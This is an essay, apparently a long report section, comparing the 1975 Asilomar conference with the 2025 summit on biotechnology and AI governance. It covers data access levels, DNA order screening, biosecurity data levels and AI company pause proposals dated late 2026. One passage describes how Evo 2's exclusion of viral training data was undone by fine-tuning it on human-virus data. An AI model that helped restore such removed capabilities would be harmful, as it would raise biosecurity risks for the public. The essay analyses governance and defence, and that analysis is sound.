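Kosmehl went to Asilomar to learn how scientists wanted to take responsibility for the risks of their work, but she found participants more worried about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology. Some working-group discussions turned into sessions on how to lobby ministers with success stories. The Next Generation Leaders preferred to win trust through community laboratories and fairer sharing of benefits. According to Kosmehl, neither group asked why trust had broken down.

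People who liked the summit also describe trust as a central concern. Kong left convinced that trust is what the field needs most. Karembu reports for ISAAA AfriCenter that her group on communication wanted developers and consumers to build trust together in the face of misinformation. Kosmehl's claim that participants neglected risk is less well supported, since Cobb attended several hours of discussion on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms, and Abugu warned against treating engagement as public relations.

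The historian and social scientist J. Benjamin Hurlbut had offered an answer to Kosmehl's question a month before the summit. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the 1975 conference matters less for its rules than for the approach to self-regulation it established, in which scientists take responsibility for governing themselves and expect public trust in return. The public may go along with this in the short run, and scientists keep their autonomy, but he argues that over time it has produced "reactive distrust". If he is right, better communication will not help much, because people object to who is in charge.

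Abugu blames misinformation and the politicisation of health and technology, which could damage trust in government regulators just as much. Karembu points out that people widely accept genetic engineering in medicine but still contest it in farming. Both uses grew out of the same research and the same conference, so self-regulation by scientists cannot be the whole explanation.

This comparison does not necessarily refute Hurlbut's argument, because a government agency has to approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. GMWatch complains that developers of some modified crops can avoid safety checks by declaring their own products similar to conventional ones. Events in Cambridge also lend his argument some support, since residents there had a real part in the decision and the dispute then died down.

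### Funding cuts and the missing threat of regulation

The biologists of 1975 had moved towards restraint because they feared outside control. Stevens and Newman quote David Baltimore, one of the organisers, telling an MIT audience in 1974 that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too constricting.

In February 2025 few people at Asilomar feared outside regulation. Kosmehl thought the new US government was unlikely to regulate much, and she had hoped scientists would take the opportunity to regulate themselves further. Instead she heard one say, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". If Baltimore described the motive correctly, scientists had less reason to restrain themselves without the threat of outside regulation.

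The threat in 2025 was to scientists' funding. Campos said he had not expected "the present moment itself" to feel historic, but the Trump administration's cuts were on everyone's mind. Those cuts led Friedrichs, the former Biden official, to make his plea to highlight the technologies' promise. In another passage that Wain-Hobson quotes from Cohen's report, Friedrichs also asked participants to balance carefully how they talked about the risks of science. Wain-Hobson took this as a request to tone down the risks and could hardly imagine a more irresponsible remark.

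That is harsh, since Friedrichs asked for balance, and cuts to biology can also stop the research that finds hazards. But his plea shows a weakness of self-governance. Public criticism of a field harms its members most when their funding is insecure, and these scientists were supposed to judge their own work at such a time.

Bossu thinks the summit gave benefits more weight than the 1975 meeting did, citing the summit's aim of reducing the risks of environmental releases while maximising their benefits. Friedrichs may have had little influence on this, because most participants already worked in biotechnology.

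Dependence on funders also limited what people were willing to consider. Kosmehl describes someone suggesting that researchers refuse money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to avoid work that could have military uses. People laughed politely, and one replied, "Then we wouldn't have any projects left."

The cuts may also make future meetings less representative, contrary to what some critics want. Cobb expects that organisers may be unable to repeat the summit's emphasis on diversity for many years, because the administration was attacking diversity programmes.

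### The failure to confront gain-of-function research

Wain-Hobson mainly objects that the summit had its priorities backwards. He writes that virologists have had engineered bird flu viruses in their freezers since 2011, and that most virologists think, but cannot prove, that these viruses could start a pandemic. Yet the participants reached agreement on mirror bacteria, which do not exist, but not on the viruses. He argues that a few virologists benefit professionally from this research while some eight billion people bear the risk.

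Stevens and Newman credit the organisers for a programme that mentioned the uncertain origin of the COVID-19 pandemic and asked which policies could "eliminate unnecessarily risky research". According to Bossu, the published entreaties also include recommendations on weighing the risks and benefits of pathogen experiments, on openness, and on preparing for laboratory escapes. Wain-Hobson was commenting on Cohen's report from early March, and the entreaties came out about three months later.

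They still did not name an existing type of virus experiment that scientists should stop. One reason may be that people disagreed about some basic facts. The civil-society signatories call a laboratory origin for COVID-19 "plausible", while Cobb says people are mistaken to blame gain-of-function research for the pandemic. Cobb also considers the research practical because it aims to find out how dangerous natural viruses could become, so he would not accept that its only benefits are professional.

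Wain-Hobson's criticism is nevertheless the most serious for anyone who sees 1975 as a model. Of all the subjects at the summit, gain-of-function research was the most similar to recombinant DNA in 1974, because identifiable laboratories were already doing it and some would have had to stop. Some signatories of the 1974 letter had to put off their own experiments, but no comparable group of virologists came forward in 2025.

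### Promises and requests

A Making Science Public blog post gives a more general explanation of why the second meeting had less force, using speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking. A promise commits the speaker to something, and a request is an attempt to get somebody else to act. A declaration changes the situation by itself if the speaker has the authority, as when a chair adjourns a meeting.

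On this account, the NIH's 1976 rules turned the scientists' promise into a declaration that bound the field. An entreaty is only a request, so it gives a regulator nothing to ratify and shifts responsibility to whoever is supposed to respond.

The 1975 statement was a promise, because participants voted to limit experiments they wanted to do. But the NIH did not depend on it as much as the argument suggests. The 1974 letter had already asked the agency to set up a committee to write guidelines. Wain-Hobson quotes the historian Susan Wright, who thinks the conference was designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop controls. The eventual rules were also stricter than those the scientists had voted for.

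Regulators can therefore act on a request if they have the authority and the text is specific enough. The entreaty on environmental releases lists hazards to assess and could be a starting point for a regulation, but it includes no sign that the people it would burden accept it. The 1974 moratorium had depended on that kind of acceptance.

*Scientific slop*, a paper on generative AI and genomics, argues that Asilomar succeeded "rhetorically while failing substantively", because competition led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade. Competition was one reason, but hundreds of studies had also found no harm. The organisers had always intended to revise the rules as evidence came in, and laboratories still use graded containment.

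The entreaty on "red lines" says that scientists will not cross them, so a working scientist who signs it accepts an obligation, but the lines have not yet been drawn. People who condemned biological weapons committed themselves to what the law already required. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) presents a joint video statement by members of the Indigenous biotechnology track. Its title suggests a shared commitment more than a request, although stewardship is too general for a regulator to enforce. None of these texts names an otherwise permitted experiment that its signatories will give up.

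Whether a request to governments defers responsibility depends on whether scientists could have acted themselves. Biologists need governments to inspect foreign weapons laboratories and license the release of microbes, but they can decide for themselves not to make mirror bacteria or more dangerous viruses. Making Science Public's argument is strongest on these last two subjects, and Kong recalls that participants had thought they might agree to forgo work on mirror life.

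Making Science Public itself offers the main defence of the entreaties, which is that several voices in open disagreement are more honest than a single voice claiming a consensus that may never have existed. This is a good reason not to force 300 people into one statement, but participants could have published their disagreements and still made binding promises on mirror life, where nobody argued for going ahead. An honest record of disagreement would also need the endorsement counts, which Rice University left out of its announcement.

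## What the summit proposed for AI in biology, and whether 1975 is a model for AI developers

The 2025 summit discussed AI as a tool for biologists and how to stop people from using it to make something dangerous. Other people have argued, mostly elsewhere, about whether the companies that build AI could restrain themselves as biologists did in 1974 and 1975. The two questions are separate, because a government could strictly control data on viruses and still leave AI companies to set their own limits.

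### Oversight from data to deployment

Imperiale chaired the AI theme with Yana Bromberg, who studies biomedical informatics at Emory University, and Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer. The level of support for an entreaty is rarely public, but Bloomfield, Black and colleagues report in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) that more than 100 researchers endorsed this theme's entreaty. The 10% rule required 30 names.

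In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg and her co-authors expect AI to greatly speed up biological discovery, but also to raise the risk of accidents and help people who want to build weapons. One of the theme's working groups agreed that oversight should differ at each stage of development. Rice University lists the stages as data access, algorithm design, molecule synthesis, and deployment. Synthesis, for example, is the last chance to stop a dangerous design before it physically exists.

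The best-known proposal is for data access levels (DALs), which would sort biological AI models by risk, much as biosafety levels sort laboratory work. A model of drought resistance in maize might be open to everyone, while a model that could help design a pathogen might be open only to approved users. The entreaty acknowledges that access levels alone would not be enough and suggests adding watermarks (hidden marks that show where data came from), encryption, checks on users' credentials, and warnings about suspicious users.

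Two other proposals are about DNA and other molecules that companies make to order. Suppliers can compare an order with known hazards, but AI can design molecules that do not closely resemble anything known. The entreaty therefore calls for "AI-resilient" screening that catches both new and known hazards. Microsoft Research reported a more robust screening system for AI-designed proteins in *Science* in October 2025. It had released a first paper in December 2024, so the summit was backing work already under way. The entreaty also proposes a confidential log of synthesis orders, using "selective revelation". Confidentiality matters because a company's orders can show competitors what it is working on.

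Bromberg and her co-authors acknowledge that many such safeguards "have yet to be developed and/or adequately evaluated". The weakened bacteria that the 1975 statement relied on were not ready either, but scientists had to postpone the experiments that required them. The abstract of the AI entreaty does not include a similar delay.

### What happened with Evo 2

Evo 2 is an AI model that learned from genomes in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text, and it can predict and generate genetic sequences. Its developers left out data on human viruses so that the model would perform poorly on them. According to Rice University, a user added such data back within a month of the model's publication and posted the altered model online.

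*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* supports the main point but corrects a detail. The developers had left out the viruses of all eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model did perform poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the paper's authors then trained the model further on human-virus data, and it improved. Their experiment is better evidence than the story of the user because they measured the effect.

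Leaving out training data resembles using weakened bacteria for containment. Containment with weakened bacteria worked because the danger was an accident and the bacteria rarely repair themselves, but someone who downloads a weakened model can repair it on purpose.

Rice University concludes that safety by design is bound to fail without shared, enforceable norms. That goes a little too far, because leaving out the data still hinders people who lack the skill to put it back. But leaving it out does little to stop skilled users as long as the data is freely available.

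### From restricting models to restricting data

Bloomfield and colleagues addressed this problem in *Science* in February 2026. Four of them, including Altman and Imperiale, had joined the entreaty. The paper expands on the entreaty's idea of access levels and concentrates on the data that developers use to train models.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by many of the same people, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Higher levels cover data that could teach a model more about dangerous properties of viruses, up to BDL-4, which covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse. Despite the name, the levels do not correspond to biosafety levels. For the most sensitive data, the authors recommend secure computing systems where approved researchers can run their programs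 on the data but take away only checked results. They would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak.

The scheme would cover only newly created data, so it would not have prevented what happened with Evo 2, because those sequences were already public. The authors expect data on what a virus's genes do to matter more than sequences alone. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if such models become good enough. If they are right, developers could publish more models openly, since users would lack the data to make them dangerous.

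In the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) traced the proposal to the Asilomar anniversary. According to the podcast's notes, they discussed enforcing it through conditions on NIH grants and a mandatory federal regime. Like the 1976 Guidelines, grant conditions alone would not bind companies that take no federal money. In January 2026, the biosecurity programme NTI|bio separately proposed grading access to the AI tools themselves, as the entreaty suggested. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two plans as complementary.

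Current practice falls well short of these proposals. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the data plan, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data are risky (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Some leading developers therefore make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Others often release biological models without basic safety assessments.

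### How dangerous is biological AI?

The leaders of the AI theme spoke about the danger very differently. In remarks that Wain-Hobson quotes from Cohen's report in *Science*, Bromberg described a split between people who are "super rosy" about new treatments and people who say "that we're going to blow up the world". Altman doubted that AI would help anyone make a bioweapon, because "there are way easier ways to wreak havoc". He still joined the entreaty and co-wrote the data proposal. This can be consistent with his doubts, since someone can think an attack unlikely and still want easy precautions against it.

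Evidence since the summit has made it harder to dismiss the risk. Experts had long taken comfort in the need for tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people rarely write down. The Virology Capabilities Test contains troubleshooting questions that require this skill. AI models scored 45%, while leading virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, according to the summary of a January 2026 podcast interview by Wiblin. He also cites research by Anthropic, an AI company, in which biologists with doctorates did better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and the benefit grew with each generation of models.

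However, answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than making the experiment work. At a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, some participants stressed that biology still depends on hands-on skill and varies between laboratories. Another noted that the research informing policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) concludes from the discussion that policymakers should assume neither that impressive answers mean real-world ability nor that today's obstacles will last. Testing a model cannot settle Altman's comparison with easier attacks, because that comparison is about what an attacker would choose to do.

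The roundtable favoured several layers of defence, and many participants thought the most practical ones were outside the models, such as screening DNA orders. The entreaty had earlier set out much the same position. The case for screening does not depend on whether Altman is right, because screening also catches people who order something dangerous without using AI.

### The AI developers' own Asilomar

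AI researchers had already held their own Asilomar meeting in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited researchers, entrepreneurs and others to the same conference centre. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have signed.

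Many of the principles are vague, as Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong*. One calls for a "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers, but it is unclear who would judge what is healthy. A developer could sign the principles without changing its work. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, found this weakness across the tech industry, where companies' ethics boards could not veto projects and professional societies had no real power to punish members who broke their codes.

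Participants in 2017 also disagreed about how seriously to take advanced AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic who attended recalls that academics disliked speculating about it because earlier overpromising had damaged their field's reputation. In October 2026 the same writer attended an event where the main topic was arguably recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. AI researchers now struggle to name a specific task that AI will certainly not be able to do soon.

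In March 2023 the institute published an open letter that cited the principles and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, but no general pause followed. Unlike the signers of the 1974 letter, most of these signers had little to give up, since presumably few were training such a system.

By autumn 2026 some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In Fountain (2026), *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, NPR asked whether they could follow the biologists' example. The report describes a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Some European biologists had the same worry about the 1974 moratorium.

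### Two readings of the precedent

Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, writes that the pause and the precautions agreed in 1975 let scientists pursue recombinant DNA research with less risk. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, writes that decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. On this favourable view of 1975, AI developers should copy the graded rules, which let most work continue and held back only the most dangerous.

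Blue and Hogan are more critical. They argue that the biologists kept control by treating a social question as a technical one, and left the public and regulators to react. AI developers who copied them would decide which risks count and then offer to manage those risks themselves. Blue and Hogan think this happened in 2017, when leading critics of the industry were absent and the discussion favoured distant catastrophes over existing harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Their complaint that the catastrophes were speculative was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because AI researchers now expect major advances soon, but their complaint about who was absent does not depend on how fast AI improves.

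The safety record cannot resolve the critics' objection, which is about who made the decision. But whether the rules worked still matters, and a later case suggests that agreement among scientists was never enough. In 2015 leading biologists, including Berg, met to discuss editing human embryos and called for caution. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Vermeer considers this a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew and did not stop him. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

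### Comparing AI development with recombinant DNA

| | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A handful of laboratories | Few companies at the forefront, with rivals close behind |
| Commercial stakes | A patent application, but no products | Companies lead the research and sell the results |
| Power to enforce | The NIH funded most of the work | No funder has a similar hold |
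| The hazard | Unknown, but mostly one question: could an altered organism escape and cause disease? | Disputed, from existing harms to loss of control |
| Containment | Laboratory barriers and weakened bacteria | Access limits and filters; nobody can recall a published model |
| Checking | Researchers could count surviving bacteria | Tests lag behind new models |

The small number of actors is the most misleading similarity between the two cases. Few laboratories could join DNA in 1975 because the method was new, but it soon became cheap, whereas few companies can train the most advanced AI because it costs so much. High costs make an agreement among the leaders easier, but they do not keep others out for long. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

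Vermeer suggests different historical models for different kinds of AI. Systems that are expensive, dangerous and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor may need international controls like those on nuclear technology. Genetic engineering is a better guide to AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Evo 2 is closer to the second kind, so the 1975 conference is a more useful model for governing biological AI than for governing the companies that train the largest models.

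Commercial interests are a greater obstacle. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise, it will simply be too late" for his approach. Participants at the 25th-anniversary reunion in 2000 agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of conflicts of interest. If commerce had made the model obsolete for biology by then, it is a poor fit for AI, where companies do most of the leading work.

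Dov Greenbaum is even more pessimistic. In *Scientific slop*, he argues that restraint succeeds only if the technology has a substitute, if people gain little by ignoring the limits, or if regulators can control a single chokepoint. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions. Biologists in 1975 had a kind of substitute, since they could often do the same experiment in a safer host.

Greenbaum is only partly right about chokepoints. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, identifies computing power as the place to enforce rules. Training a leading model takes a lot of specialised hardware, which a regulator could find and monitor. But Greenbaum is writing mainly about the use of AI in science, where the output spreads as soon as someone publishes it, and hardware controls would do little to stop that.

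### The company proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each took a step that invites comparison with 1975. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a system to act as people intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new leading models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable AI.

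By delaying, Anthropic gave up something of its own, which the 2025 entreaties mostly did not involve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so the company was acting on a potential risk, as the biologists did in 1974. Tying releases to better filters also resembles the 1975 principle of matching containment to risk.

But the 1974 moratorium covered the whole field for about seven months and led to binding rules. Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic, which decides when to resume and is continuing smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that estimate is right, the delay is valuable mainly as an example, and only if other companies follow it.

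OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to the 1975 agreement. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Like the biologists' system, this one is graded, and it directly addresses the collective action problem. It is still only a proposal, and OpenAI has not given up a training run by making it.

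The companies would also need a way to measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The biologists' risk estimates were also guesses, but they were about harm, whereas perplexity measures general skill. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, which is more than most calls for a slowdown have achieved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he also objected that the score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expects its use to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. Even with a better measure, someone would have to decide whether a company's safeguards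 were adequate and what to do if it went ahead without them, as the NIH did for university biologists in 1976.
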